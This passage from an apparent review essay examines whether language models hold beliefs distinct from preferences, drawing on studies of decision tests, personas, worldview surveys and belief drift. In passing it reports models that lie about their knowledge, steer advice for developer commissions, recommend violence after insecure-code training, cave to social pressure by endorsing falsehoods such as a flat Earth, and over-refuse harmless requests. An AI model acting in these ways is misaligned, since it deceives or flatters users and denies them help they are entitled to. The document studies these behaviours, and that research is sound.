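The philosopher Huw Price replied that we should match the desire with the credence that A is good *given that A happens*. The new information doesn't change that credence, so this version avoids the problem. Lewis's argument also assumes perfect coherence. Language models are only moderately coherent, so the argument has limited force against a rough version of the reduction. A more ordinary difficulty is that a model could be confident that the train would be good for the user and still recommend the plane, perhaps because its developers earn a commission on flights. To explain the recommendation,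 we would need to say what the model wants as well as what it thinks is good.

Active inference, a theory of brain and behaviour developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, reduces preference to belief in a different way. It treats an agent's preferences as prior expectations about what the agent will observe. A person expects to be warm. When she is cold, this expectation is wrong, and she makes it right by putting on a coat. The agent chooses the plan with the lowest expected free energy, which we can write as

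G(plan) = −E[ln P(o)] − (expected gain in information)

where E is the average over the outcomes o that the plan might lead to, and P(o) is the probability the agent's prior gives to each outcome. The term ln P(o) does the job of a utility. If the prior gives 0.8 to being warm and 0.2 to being cold, warmth is worth ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, more than cold.

We can turn any utility function over a finite list of outcomes into a prior by making P(o) proportional to e^U(o), so the mathematics alone doesn't favour either concept. Belief and preference differ in how the agent responds when an expectation fails. If a person has been cold for a week, an ordinary belief that she will be warm should weaken, but the expectation that sends her to fetch a coat has to persist. That expectation works like the shopping list in Anscombe's example, which guides what the shopper buys, rather than the detective's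 record of what he bought. By the functional definitions it is a preference, even though the theory represents it as a probability.

A similar ambiguity affects language models, whose probabilities for the next token serve both as a prediction of text and as a rule for what to write. Yamin and colleagues note that many post-training methods trade off expected utility against staying close to a default policy. If q₀(a) is the default probability of an answer a, and U(a) is its expected utility, the best compromise (with equal weight on both aims) is

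q(a) ∝ q₀(a) · e^U(a)

Suppose the default model recommends the train and the plane equally often, and post-training then gives the train a reward 1.39 higher than the plane's. The new model recommends the train 80 per cent of the time. A model with no such reward would do the same if it had learned from text in which assistants recommend the train 80 per cent of the time. We can describe the first model as having acquired a preference and the second as predicting an assistant, but we can't tell them apart from their recommendations alone.

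### Testing beliefs without assuming a utility function

Yamin and colleagues found that some claims about belief are testable even if we know nothing about a model's utilities. They ask the model for a probability in one conversation and for a decision about the same case in another, so neither answer can influence the other. They also need to know the truth about each case.

A model may give many patients the same 30 per cent chance of disease. If that figure reflects all the model's information about the disease, its decisions shouldn't be related to which of these patients are ill. If it orders tests more often for the patients who turn out to be ill, it must be using information that it left out of its stated probability. A fixed view of how bad each kind of mistake is couldn't produce this pattern, because it would apply equally to every patient in the group.

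A model that stated random probabilities and acted at random would pass this test. Yamin and colleagues therefore add a second condition, that as the model's stated probability of disease rises, its choices must shift towards actions that are more worthwhile if the patient is ill. They tested both conditions on diagnostic tasks in four medical settings. The models' decisions revealed information that their stated probabilities left out, but the discrepancy was small for the strongest models.

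These tests assume that utilities depend only on the action and on whether the patient is ill, not on the patient's description. Without this assumption, we could explain any behaviour by saying that the model likes doing what it does in each case. Suppose a model likes testing older people. Older people are more likely to have kidney disease, so the model's choices would carry information about the disease even if it had no belief about who was ill. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that nothing observable distinguishes such a preference from a belief, and they choose to count it as part of the belief. Their framework therefore can't provide independent evidence for belief over this kind of preference.

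### One degree of belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder make it harder for such a preference to explain everything, because they require one number to account for many kinds of answer. They tested nine models, from Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights to GPT-5.6 Terra. The table lists the 16 outputs they asked for in each of three settings (kidney disease, Werewolf and social science experiments), with examples from the kidney disease setting.

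| What the model had to do | Number of outputs | What the prompt specified |
|---|---|---|
| State a probability, pick a range for it, or rate the likelihood in words | 3 | No decision to make |
| Decide whether to screen the patient | 1 | No threshold or payoffs |
| Screen if the probability is at least 5, 10, 20 or 33.3 per cent | 4 | The threshold |
| Accept or decline a bet that wins 19, 9, 4 or 2 points, or loses 1 | 4 | The payoffs |
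| Decide when a missed case is 19, 9, 4 or 2 times as bad as a false alarm | 4 | The costs |

In the last three rows, a bet that pays 4 to 1, a missed case that is four times as bad as a false alarm, and an instruction to act at 20 per cent all set the same threshold for someone who maximises expected points or minimises expected cost.

The researchers used some of the cases to fit the formula that links a yes-or-no decision to the hidden degree of belief z, with a separate α and β for each question. For the remaining cases, they inferred z from the three likelihood questions and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers. For the most capable models, the predictions accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the outputs.

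They also tested whether an observer could predict answers to a kind of question that had played no part in the fitting. For this they built the threshold τ from the prompt into the formula and used the same α and β for all three framings:

logit Pr(yes | z) = α + β · [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

We can apply this to the two models that ordered the kidney test, with α = 0 and β = 2. The cautious model, with z at 0.3 and a threshold of 0.2, orders the test about 75 per cent of the time. The other, with z at 0.6 and a threshold of 0.5, orders it 69 per cent of the time. The models are hard to tell apart by how often they order the test, but the cautious one accepts the 2-to-1 bet 42 per cent of the time and the other accepts it 90 per cent of the time.

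Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on two of the framings and predicted the third, and did the same with the three settings. Predictions for the most capable models remained very accurate, even when both the framing and the setting were new, but less capable models became noticeably harder to predict. A single stated probability also recovered over 90 per cent of the predictive performance for the best models, so we may not need 16 questions to estimate what such a model believes.

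If a model follows its instructions, its fitted threshold should equal the one in the prompt, however the prompt frames it. Of the three models used to illustrate this, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest. Weaker models often had a higher threshold for a bet than for an equivalent decision about costs. Such a model might give an event a 60 per cent probability and still decline a 2-to-1 bet on it.

The one hidden number could still explain both answers, despite their apparent incoherence, if the model needs more confidence to bet than to act in other ways. Smolin and Wilder point out that risk aversion could rationalise this, but they take no position on whether it is rational. The weaker model could also have misunderstood the bet. The results show that the threshold changed, but not whether a preference caused the change.

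**Shared reasoning.** Models often reason in writing before they answer, and this reasoning differs from one run to the next. Smolin and Wilder asked Gemma 3 (12 billion weights) and DeepSeek V3.2 to reason about questions such as how likely a patient was to have kidney disease, without yet asking for a number. For each of 30 cases per setting, they collected five pieces of reasoning, then asked for a probability five times after each one. Typically, about half of the variation in the answers about a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

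In a further test, the researchers asked all 16 questions after each of 20 pieces of reasoning about the same case. They then used the likelihood answers to predict the decisions, and the decisions to predict the likelihood answers. The predictions were generally better, sometimes by a large margin, when both sets of answers followed the same piece of reasoning, but they were still useful when the reasoning differed.

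This is some of the study's best evidence for belief. The reasoning prompt was only about how likely something was, yet the differences it produced carried over to later bets and decisions. A fixed preference for ordering tests wouldn't produce those differences. Even if the model was only staying consistent with what it had already written, its earlier conclusions about the facts were guiding its later choices, which is much of what a belief does.

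However, the study mostly tests whether a model can combine its estimate with values that someone else has given it, rather than separating the model's beliefs from its own preferences. For 12 of the 13 decisions, the prompt included a threshold, payoffs or costs. Only the plain decision left the model to weigh the possible mistakes itself, and even there the prompt sometimes stated a goal. In the social science setting, for example, the goal was to favour the treatment likely to have the largest positive effect.

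The design also favors belief as an explanation. Each question stayed the same across 500 cases, so the facts varied a great deal while the consequences of mistakes did not. Unsurprisingly, the variable linked to the facts explains most of the differences. With one patient and 500 sets of consequences, the same method would have made preference look far more important. Adding a second hidden number didn't improve the predictions, but there was little in the cases to make a model's values change from one to the next.

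### Giving the model its beliefs and inferring its preferences

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) told models how other players would behave and inferred the models' preferences from their choices.

In one of the three games Abels and colleagues use, a model and a scripted partner each receive 10 tokens per round and decide how many to contribute to a common project. Suppose each contributed token returns 0.6 to the contributor and 0.8 to the other player (these returns are invented). A model that contributes a token loses 0.4 and gives its partner 0.8, which looks generous. But if the partner copies the model's last move, the model gets 0.8 back in the next round and ends up 0.4 ahead. A selfish model that expects to be copied should therefore contribute, so we can't infer generosity from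 a contribution without knowing what the model expects. Abels and colleagues avoid this problem by stating the partner's rule in the prompt.

They describe preferences with a utility function. X is the model's own total payoff, Y is the partner's, and E is the effect on the environment:

U = (1/10) · { m · [(1 − a) · X + a · Y] − e · |X − Y| + v · E }

The parameter m is the weight on material payoffs, and a is the share of m that goes to the partner. The weight e measures dislike of inequality (a negative value means a preference for it), and v is the weight on the environment. The absolute values of m, e and v add up to 1.

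A model with clear preferences may still choose badly, so they also fitted five features of its decision-making. These were how closely it follows the values it assigns to actions, how much it discounts later rounds, how often it looks only one round ahead, how inclined it is to repeat its last move and how often it picks at random. They fitted all of this to the choices of Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8 in 500 scenarios per game.

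The researchers compared these fits with the models' choices in 15 separate tests of preference, ten of them established and five they designed themselves. Without a persona, all three models gave about equal weight to their own and their partner's payoff in the tests, but close to zero weight to their partner's payoff in the games. Poor planning alone can't explain the gap, because even in the final round, with no later moves to plan for, the models earned more for themselves than the tests predicted.

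Abels and colleagues also gave the models 24 personas with different priorities. The fitted preferences broadly matched the instructions, but not always. A persona told to care only about the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.985 in a game about avoiding a shared loss, but 0.423 in one about managing a common resource. Letting the preferences depart from the instructions improved predictions of new choices, as did fitting the decision-making features instead of assuming perfect planning. Parameters fitted in one game usually predicted the chosen action in another at least as accurately as an ideal planner with the instructed preferences did.

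These results give preference some of the predictive support that Smolin and Wilder found for belief. But Abels and colleagues say that fitting preferences and decision-making jointly doesn't uniquely separate them. A low contribution could mean that a model gives little weight to its partner's interests, or that it didn't plan ahead. Their fitting method favours careful, far-sighted planning unless the data suggest otherwise, so it will tend to attribute ambiguous choices to preference.

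A model may also ignore its partner's rule after being told it. If the model expects the partner to behave differently, its false belief may look like selfishness in the fit. Smolin and Wilder have the reverse problem, since a model that ignores the stated penalties for mistakes would appear to have a different threshold.

A fairer comparison would change beliefs and preferences separately and leave the model to weigh the outcomes. In the kidney example, researchers could vary the patient's symptoms in some prompts and the pain of the test in others. The model should be less willing to order a more painful test, but the probability it states and the bets it accepts should stay the same. Worse symptoms should change all three. If the pain of the test also changed the stated probability, it would suggest that the model's preferences were distorting its estimates.

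### Beliefs or preference weights?

The difficulty also affects what researchers call the things they measure. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked eight versions of four families of models to choose between pairs of options. In one theme the options were drugs, rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. In every pair, each drug was better in at least one respect. They then fitted a weight β to each attribute:

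logit Pr(choose A) = β₀ + Σ β · (A's level − B's level)

Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.5, safety has a weight of 0.5, β₀ is 0, and the two drugs tie on the other two attributes. Drug A has high efficacy and low safety, and drug B has medium efficacy and high safety. If each step between levels counts as 1, A is one step ahead on efficacy and two behind on safety. The total is 1.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, so the model should choose A about 62 per cent of the time, mainly because of efficacy.

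The fitted weights correctly predicted 80.4 per cent of choices on new pairs. But when the models were asked to name the attribute that mattered most, their answers matched the fitted weights only 61.0 per cent of the time. Some, but not all, of the mismatches were close calls between two important attributes. Freedman and Toni examined 314 cases in which the stated attribute differed from the fitted one. Removing the information about the fitted attribute changed the choice in 59.2 per cent of these cases, while removing the information about the stated attribute changed it in 36.0 per cent.

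Freedman and Toni interpret the weights as evidence of "superficial belief", their term for a stable pattern in how a model behaves, whatever its internal structure. Many economists would call them preference weights, since they measure how much of one attribute a model will give up for another. On that reading, the study is about preferences and a model's limited ability to report them.

There is still some reason to use the word "belief", because the prompt asked the models to choose whichever drug would most improve patients' health over five years. A model might give efficacy a large weight because it believes that efficacy improves health or because it values efficacy for its own sake, and the fitted formula would be the same either way. One could separate these explanations by telling the model that, for this disease, patients do equally well however regularly they take the drug. If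 adherence mattered only as a means to health, its weight should fall to about zero. A model that valued adherence for its own sake would still choose the drug that patients take more reliably.

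## Whose beliefs they are and how firmly they are held

Suppose an experiment showed that a model chose a drug because it believed the drug would improve patients' health, not because it valued one of the drug's qualities for its own sake. That belief could explain the model's other choices only if the same believer made them and still held the belief at the time. We can usually assume both with people, but a language model takes part in thousands of conversations at once, plays different characters in them, and often begins a conversation with no record of any other.

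### The weights, the instance and the thread

Suppose two travellers ask the same assistant how to get from Paris to Lyon. One mentions that a strike has closed the line, so the assistant tells him to fly, but it tells the other to take the train. If the weights hold the beliefs, one believer seems to think both that the trains are running and that they aren't. Treating each conversation as a separate agent, as Goldstein does, removes the contradiction.

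In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers similarly thinks that we talk to quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, and that each one belongs to the memory thread of a conversation rather than to a model or a piece of hardware. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, list the five things he looks for in such an entity. It should actually process what we write and produce the replies, persist through the conversation, be a single unified system, have coherent beliefs and desires, and have the beliefs and desires it appears to have.

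The model itself, meaning the function that the weights define, meets these standards poorly. It doesn't change during a conversation, so it can't learn about the strike, and its behavior varies too much between conversations for one set of beliefs to fit. A particular computer also meets them poorly, because a server in New York may process one message and a server in Texas the next, and each server handles many conversations at once.

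The instance avoids these problems because it belongs to a single conversation. But some services switch models partway through, for example from a fast model to one that reasons before it answers. If the instance holds the beliefs, the switch replaces one believer with another. Chalmers prefers to treat the thread as the believer, since it continues as long as the new model takes over the conversation's text.

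Beckmann and Butlin prefer the instance to the thread because they think the text leaves out much of what unifies a believer. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that only the transcript and the unchanged weights connect one step of processing to the next, and that the lasting conversational partner is therefore an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention heads carry forward much more than the transcript does. For every token, each head stores numbers that it can look up when the model processes later tokens. In the version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, a prediction made after 100 earlier tokens draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 such links between tokens, each carrying 128 numbers.

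Some of this stored information resembles a plan. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with one ending in "grab it", they found that it represented "rabbit" before starting the new line, and that this influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. If another model took over after the first two words, it would receive those words but not the plan, and might end the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that changing the model probably results in a new mind. When the same model moves to another server, however, it can rebuild nearly identical activations from the transcript.

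This argument works better for plans than for many beliefs. The news of the strike is in the transcript, so any competent model that took over would find it there and still advise the traveller to fly. The same is true of written reasoning, such as the reasoning that made Smolin and Wilder's models more consistent across questions. The instance matters more when a model has drawn a conclusion without writing it down.

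### The author and the character

Attributing beliefs to the instance or the thread leaves out personas. Much of the text in pretraining is by or about people, and Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that to predict it well, a language model has to track what those people believe and want. It therefore learns to simulate many characters, and post-training refines one of these characters, the Assistant. They compare the language model to an author and the Assistant to a character in a story, and say it makes sense to attribute beliefs and goals to the character even if we hesitate to attribute them to the author.

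The author's own information still matters in this comparison. Marks and colleagues discuss a character who says that water boils at 50°C. The author may know better and want the character to be wrong, or may share the mistake. Marks and colleagues think something like a shared mistake explains why assistants have miscounted the letters in "strawberry". On their account, the underlying language model lacks the information needed to answer correctly, so it can't produce a character who has it. In that case, we have to look at the underlying model, not just the persona, to explain what the Assistant says.

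They also imagine a model that post-training has taught to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It might play a character called Alice, who knows the results and lies about knowing them. Or it might normally play Alice but switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, whenever someone mentions those Olympics. In the second case, no character would be lying, because Bob doesn't know the results. Bob's beliefs would explain that answer but would be little help in predicting the next, which Alice might give. To predict that, we would need to know what the model has stored and when it switches characters.

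The Assistant's preferences can also affect what the model writes for other speakers. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user offers two tasks and says that a coin flip will decide between them. Heads meant a probability puzzle, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes, and tails meant helping someone do serious harm. They stopped the message just before the result and had Claude complete the user's sentence. Claude gave "heads" a probability of 88 per cent and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions of the message, including some where tails meant the preferred task, Claude tended to favour the result that led to the task it preferred. The base model usually gave the two results nearly equal probabilities.

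Marks and colleagues suggest that the language model may have acquired the Assistant's preferences itself, that it may expect stories to turn out as the Assistant would like, or that the Assistant's traits may leak into everything the model writes. On any of these explanations, a preference influences text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. The result is also hard to explain by belief alone, because a fair coin is no more likely to land on the side we hope for. Even if the 88 per cent is only a forecast of how the text continues, we need preference to explain it.

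Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant's traits explain everything an AI assistant does. They also leave open whether the language model has aims of its own or is more like an operating system on which the Assistant runs.

### Why personas might be the believers

Beckmann and Butlin take the idea further and suggest that personas might be minds. They use "persona" to mean a stable profile that we can recognise again and interpret as a character with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. They consider two versions of this view, shown in the last two rows of the table.

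| What might hold the beliefs | What one believer would be | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The function that the weights define | Behaves too differently in different conversations |
| The physical instance | One machine running the model | Machines share conversations, and conversations share machines |
| The virtual instance | The model running on one conversation | Its character can change partway through |
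| The thread | One conversation, even if another model takes over | A change of model can destroy unwritten plans |
| The instance-persona | One character within one conversation | Begins with another character's memories |
| The model-persona | One character in all its conversations | Has no memories that connect the conversations |

The main reason to attribute beliefs to personas is that personas are coherent. An instance can begin as a helpful assistant and end up malicious, and no single set of beliefs and desires explains both parts of the conversation well. If we treat the two characters as separate, we can predict each of them, which on an interpretationist theory is a good reason to attribute the beliefs to the characters. Beckmann and Butlin add that if anything connected with a language model can be harmed, it is probably something with coherent preferences, and such preferences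 seem to belong to personas.

This is more convincing if characters are more than labels that we put on a continuous range of behaviour, and Beckmann and Butlin cite several findings that suggest they are. A model trained to write insecure code may also start to recommend violence in answer to unrelated questions. The training seems to push the model's activations in a direction that affects its character in general, and models trained on quite different bad advice shift in much the same direction.

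Christina Lu and colleagues had three models play 275 roles and recorded the average activations for each role. Four dimensions accounted for 70 per cent of the differences between roles in a Gemma model, compared with eight in a Qwen model and 19 in a Llama model. The most important dimension ran from roles close to the default assistant, such as teacher and librarian, to roles such as ghost and demon. The researchers then held a conversation that gradually led the Qwen model to claim that it was conscious. Its activations drifted away from the assistant end during the conversation, and when the researchers prevented the drift, the claims stopped.

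Chalmers has heard from many people who believed they had awakened a conscious being in a chatbot, and he calls this sort of character Aura. Beckmann and Butlin tested how Aura persists from one reply to the next. They took a conversation in which Qwen had become Aura and edited the activations stored from its earlier replies, without changing the text. When they asked it ten times who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a language model every time with it. They describe the experiment as preliminary, but it suggests that a persona persists partly through activations that aren't in the transcript.

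There are good objections to treating a change of persona as a change of believer. The character of Phineas Gage, a railway worker, changed drastically after an iron rod went through his head, but we still say he was the same man. The new persona also has access to what the old one learned. If a traveller tells the Assistant about the strike and the conversation then drifts until Aura is answering, Aura can use the news too. It would be odd to say that Aura is a new believer who arrived already holding that belief.

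If Aura is instead one believer across all its conversations, it can hold contradictory beliefs, because one user might tell it that an event happened and another that it didn't. Beckmann and Butlin reply that this is no stranger than a person believing different things at different times, since different experiences explain the difference in both cases. That may be right, but to explain any particular answer we would still have to know which conversation it came from. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the two persona views can't be easily dismissed, and leave the virtual instance, the instance-persona and the model-persona as the three serious candidates.

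### Are beliefs steadier than preferences?

The case for starting from belief includes the claim that preferences vary with the persona more than beliefs do. If every persona is a separate believer, this means only that personas of the same model share more of their beliefs than of their preferences. Two sisters may agree about how long the train takes and disagree about where to go on holiday, but that doesn't make either sister's beliefs steadier than her preferences.

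Beckmann and Butlin cite evidence about both preferences and beliefs. In Gemma, a task's score on the preference vector depends on what the current persona likes. Lampinen and colleagues found that a direction separating the claims a model represents as true from those it represents as false also depends on the persona. This counts against the view that a model has a single fixed set of beliefs and only its desires change with the persona.

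However, Sturgeon and colleagues found that a model can play a historical figure convincingly while its representations of truth stay largely intact. Training that makes a model generally malicious changes those representations more. Beckmann and Butlin infer that historical roles are shallower than personas. For example, a model playing Charles Darwin might say it has never heard of DNA while its activations still represent facts about DNA as true.

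The claim that beliefs are steadier is therefore more plausible for roles a user sets up in a prompt than for characters that training has changed throughout. To test it properly, researchers would need to measure beliefs and preferences in the same set of personas. Those personas would also need to differ in their opinions about the world, whereas Gemma's differed mainly in their tastes.

### Worldviews

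In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) argue that beliefs about the world lie deeper than personas. They imagine two equally helpful and harmless assistants, one that believes people are basically good and one that believes they are selfish. If a user asks whether to give another chance to someone who treated her unfairly, the first might encourage forgiveness and the second might advise caution. The two have the same persona, so their beliefs about human nature would explain the difference.

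The researchers gave two surveys to eight models from six developers. One survey measures what psychologists call primal beliefs, which are very general beliefs about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive (meaning that it has intentions and isn't just a mechanism). It has 18 statements, each scored from 0 to 5. In a sample of 5,171 adults, the average scores were 3.35 for good, 2.88 for safe, 3.83 for enticing and 3.01 for alive. As a group, the models scored below the human average on all four, and the gap was largest for alive. The human sample was self-selected and mostly American, so these are gaps from that sample rather than from people in general.

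The other survey has 42 questions covering 119 possible positions on subjects such as human nature, knowledge and morality. Nobody has collected human norms for it. All eight models agreed on 53 of the positions every time they took the survey. They disagreed most about a few matters, including whether morality has a source beyond this world.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues then put a single sentence before the questions, such as "You are a philosopher." Telling a model that it was a philosopher or an AI agent had no effect on its primal beliefs, and telling it that it was a tax accountant, or one who helps clients evade tax, had small effects. The same sentences changed more of the answers to the wider survey. For example, the philosopher sentence moved answers towards a spiritual view of reality, and the accountant sentence moved them towards respect for hierarchy.

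They interpret primal beliefs as something like stable dispositions, and the wider survey as more sensitive to the role. A simpler explanation is that we can infer something about a person's attitude to authority from her job, but almost nothing about whether she thinks the universe is alive. Prompts about the nature of the world had more effect. A 171-word passage about mindfulness, emptiness and boundless care moderately raised the scores for safe and alive, and a 60-message conversation between two copies of a model raised all four scores. So the primal beliefs were stable under short job descriptions, but not under context in general.

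The comparison between a base model and its post-trained version also fits poorly with the idea that worldviews lie beneath the persona. The base version of Llama 3.1 scored within the human range for good, safe and alive, and just below it for enticing. The post-trained version scored significantly lower on the first three. Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that a model trained to detect harmful requests may come to represent the world as more dangerous, though one pair of models can't establish this. If they are right, the training that produces the Assistant also changes the model's beliefs about the world.

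#### Do survey answers measure belief?

The answers are at least fairly stable. When the researchers reworded all 18 statements about primal beliefs, the average scores on the two versions had a correlation of 0.99. On the wider survey, a model answering the same question twice chose different options 13 per cent of the time on average, while two different models chose different options 22 per cent of the time.

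But a stable answer isn't necessarily a belief. The base model received each statement as part of a written dialogue between a user and an assistant, and it may have predicted what a typical person would reply. Its scores would then fall within the human range whatever it believed. A post-trained model may have learned to give the reply that suits a cautious assistant. "The world is good" is also partly an evaluation, so agreeing with it may express something closer to a preference.

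Lopez-Sola and colleagues use "belief" in a functional sense, for whatever helps explain and predict a model's behaviour. By that standard, the answers count as beliefs only if they predict something besides other survey answers. The researchers found that models that moved towards moral relativism under a prompt also tended to respond safely to dangerous requests more often, with a correlation of 0.66. But these models also tended to refuse harmless requests more often (0.53), so the link may reflect a general readiness to refuse. The forgiveness example would make a better test. We could take the models that rate human nature most and least favourably, give them hundreds of requests for advice about other people, and see whether the ratings predict the advice.

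### Five facts under pressure

Even if a model has beliefs about the world, it may give them up under sustained argument. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested whether models protect some beliefs more than others. If a friend tells us that she has moved to Germany, we readily update our beliefs, but if she argues that 2 + 2 = 5, we keep our belief even if we can't immediately answer her argument. Sokol and colleagues call a belief core if giving it up would mean revising many others that depend on it. They distinguish this from certainty, because we can be completely certain of something on which very little depends.

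The researchers chose five facts for the test: the Earth isn't flat, people have landed on the Moon, evolution is true, 2 + 2 = 4, and Barcelona isn't the capital of Spain. They regard the last as the least central. In October 2025 they tested eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, and in February 2026 they tested eight successors, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Every model began by rejecting the false claim. The researchers then put it under social pressure or gave it general arguments about the limits of what a language model can know, but never offered evidence against the particular fact.

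A model failed if it endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgement about the true one. Every model failed on every fact in at least one conversation. Social pressure was enough to make the models of October 2025 fail. Some of their successors resisted it and gave way only after a longer exchange about whether they could justify any of their claims. They tended to hold their position while they had a rebuttal and to withdraw when they had none left. Many people would admit that they couldn't answer the argument and keep the belief anyway, but none of the models that gave way did this.

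Sokol and colleagues conclude that these five facts didn't function as core beliefs under these conditions, not that the models have no core beliefs. They ran each test five times and counted a single failure as enough, so the results show that models can give way but not how often. They tried no comparable conversations about less central facts, so the models may still have held the chosen facts somewhat more firmly than others. They also didn't test people, some of whom might give way too.

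The results also don't establish that the models stopped believing the facts. A model may go along with a user, follow what it takes to be an instruction, or start to pretend without saying so. After GPT-4o accepted that the Earth was flat, it described horizons as edges and the sun as a lamp circling overhead. Someone reasoning from a new belief might do this, but so would a novelist developing an invented world.

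Suspending judgement also differs from endorsing a falsehood. A student who loses an argument about scepticism may say she can't be sure she has hands, but still use them to pack her bag. Similarly, if a model says it has suspended judgement about the shape of the Earth, we could test it by asking for the shortest flight path from Paris to Tokyo. If it still calculates the path over a globe, a belief that the Earth is round explains the calculation better than the professed doubt does.

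A belief also doesn't have to be core to explain behaviour. A traveller's belief that the last train leaves at 22:00 can explain their plans for the whole evening, even though they would drop it if the departure board showed a different time. The experiment casts more doubt on predictions about long conversations, in which the user may push back many times.

### Drift without an argument

In most conversations, nobody is trying to overturn a model's beliefs. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much models' answers change as text builds up in the context window. They asked each model a set of questions, gave it a task, then asked the same questions again. They also tested the models' actions, for instance by checking whether a model that says it supports veganism books a table at a vegan restaurant.

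In one part of the study, two models debated moral dilemmas and whether to answer risky requests, each trying to convince the other. In another, the models read political texts of up to 80,000 words and then answered 51 questions on issues such as gun control. The table shows the percentage of answers and actions that changed sides.

| Model | Answers after debate | Actions after debate | Answers after reading | Actions after reading |
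|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 | 25.6 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 23.3 |

GPT-5 changed its answers up to 72.7 per cent of the time when another model used a set persuasive technique on it. Models that searched for material and took notes on it changed less than models that read long texts, and GPT-5's answers changed only 1.7 per cent of the time. In the persuasion experiments, answers changed mostly in the first few rounds, but actions kept changing as the conversation went on. A model's early answers may therefore be a poor guide to what it will do later.

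These figures are large, but they may not measure changes in belief. Geng and colleagues count any stance on a statement as a stated belief, and their questions are mostly about what to support. A model that starts to oppose a ban on single-use plastics may have changed its estimate of how much the ban would achieve, or it may now give less weight to reducing plastic waste. Under the definitions used here, only the change of estimate is a change of belief. The study shows that context can change a model's opinions, but not whether it changes beliefs more than preferences. It also used different questions for debate and for reading, so the difference between their results may come partly from the subject matter.

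The weights contribute the same thing to every conversation, so each new one starts from the same place. This can explain why a model answers thousands of users' first messages similarly, even if the instances' beliefs soon diverge. It suggests that we should attribute beliefs about general facts to the weights, and attribute to the instance what it has learned or conceded during the conversation.

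### Revision or compliance

Helton's point that beliefs have to be able to change with the evidence is a natural reply to all these findings. It is reasonable for reading, where the texts contain arguments and evidence, but much less so for the five facts, where nobody gave the models any evidence against the fact itself. In that experiment, one group of models gave in to social pressure, which looks like compliance, while the other withdrew claims after losing an argument, which looks more like revision, even if the argument was a bad reason to revise.

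Geng and colleagues tested whether the content of the reading caused the changes. They blanked out up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each question and tested the models again. In this smaller test, Grok 4 changed its answers 90 per cent of the time after reading the full conservative texts, and 83 to 90 per cent of the time after reading the blanked versions. The researchers conclude that the general framing matters more than specific information. However, Grok changed its answers almost as often, 77 to 90 per cent of the time, when it read only the related sentences. Either part of the text seems to have been enough to change its answers. The blanked versions may also have contained arguments in sentences that didn't resemble the question.

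Repeating an objection would be a cleaner test. Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.9, and a user says it is false. If the user is four times as likely to say this when the claim is false as when it is true, the odds in favour of the claim should fall from 9:1 to 9:4, a probability of 0.69. If the user then repeats the objection three times without adding anything, the probability should stay at 0.69. A model that treated every repetition as new evidence would end up with odds of 9:4⁴, or 9:256, a probability of about 0.03. A model that was merely giving in might also change its answer by the fourth time, so repetition separates good revision from both of these failures.

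The order of the evidence shouldn't matter much either. A model that reads a case for a policy and a case against it should reach about the same view in either order, just as the texts "x x y" and "y x x" gave source A the same probability. If a model always agrees with the case it read last, it is following its context, and we could predict its answer without mentioning belief.

To detect compliance, we could change who the answer is for while keeping the evidence the same. Suppose a model says that a medicine is dangerous, then agrees that it is safe after the user insists. We could ask it, in the same conversation, to write a note for a pharmacist who wants an independent opinion. If it writes that the medicine is dangerous, it was humouring the user. If it writes that the medicine is safe, it may have changed its mind, or it may still be writing what the user wants to read. In a stronger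 test, the user would say that he was only testing the model and has no opinion. A model that had given in to the user should then return to its original answer, while one that had changed its view because of a clinical trial should keep the new view, since the trial is still in the context window.

Sokol and colleagues also suggest looking inside models to see whether the representation of the fact changes when the answer does. But if representations of truth depend on the persona, as Lampinen and colleagues found, such a change might mean only that the model had switched to a different character. Researchers could check this by holding the activations near the assistant end of the main dimension of character, as Lu and colleagues did, while a user applies social pressure in one conversation and presents good evidence in another. If the model then resisted the pressure but still responded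 to the evidence, a change of character would explain its earlier compliance, and the Assistant's beliefs would be steadier than they had seemed from its answers.
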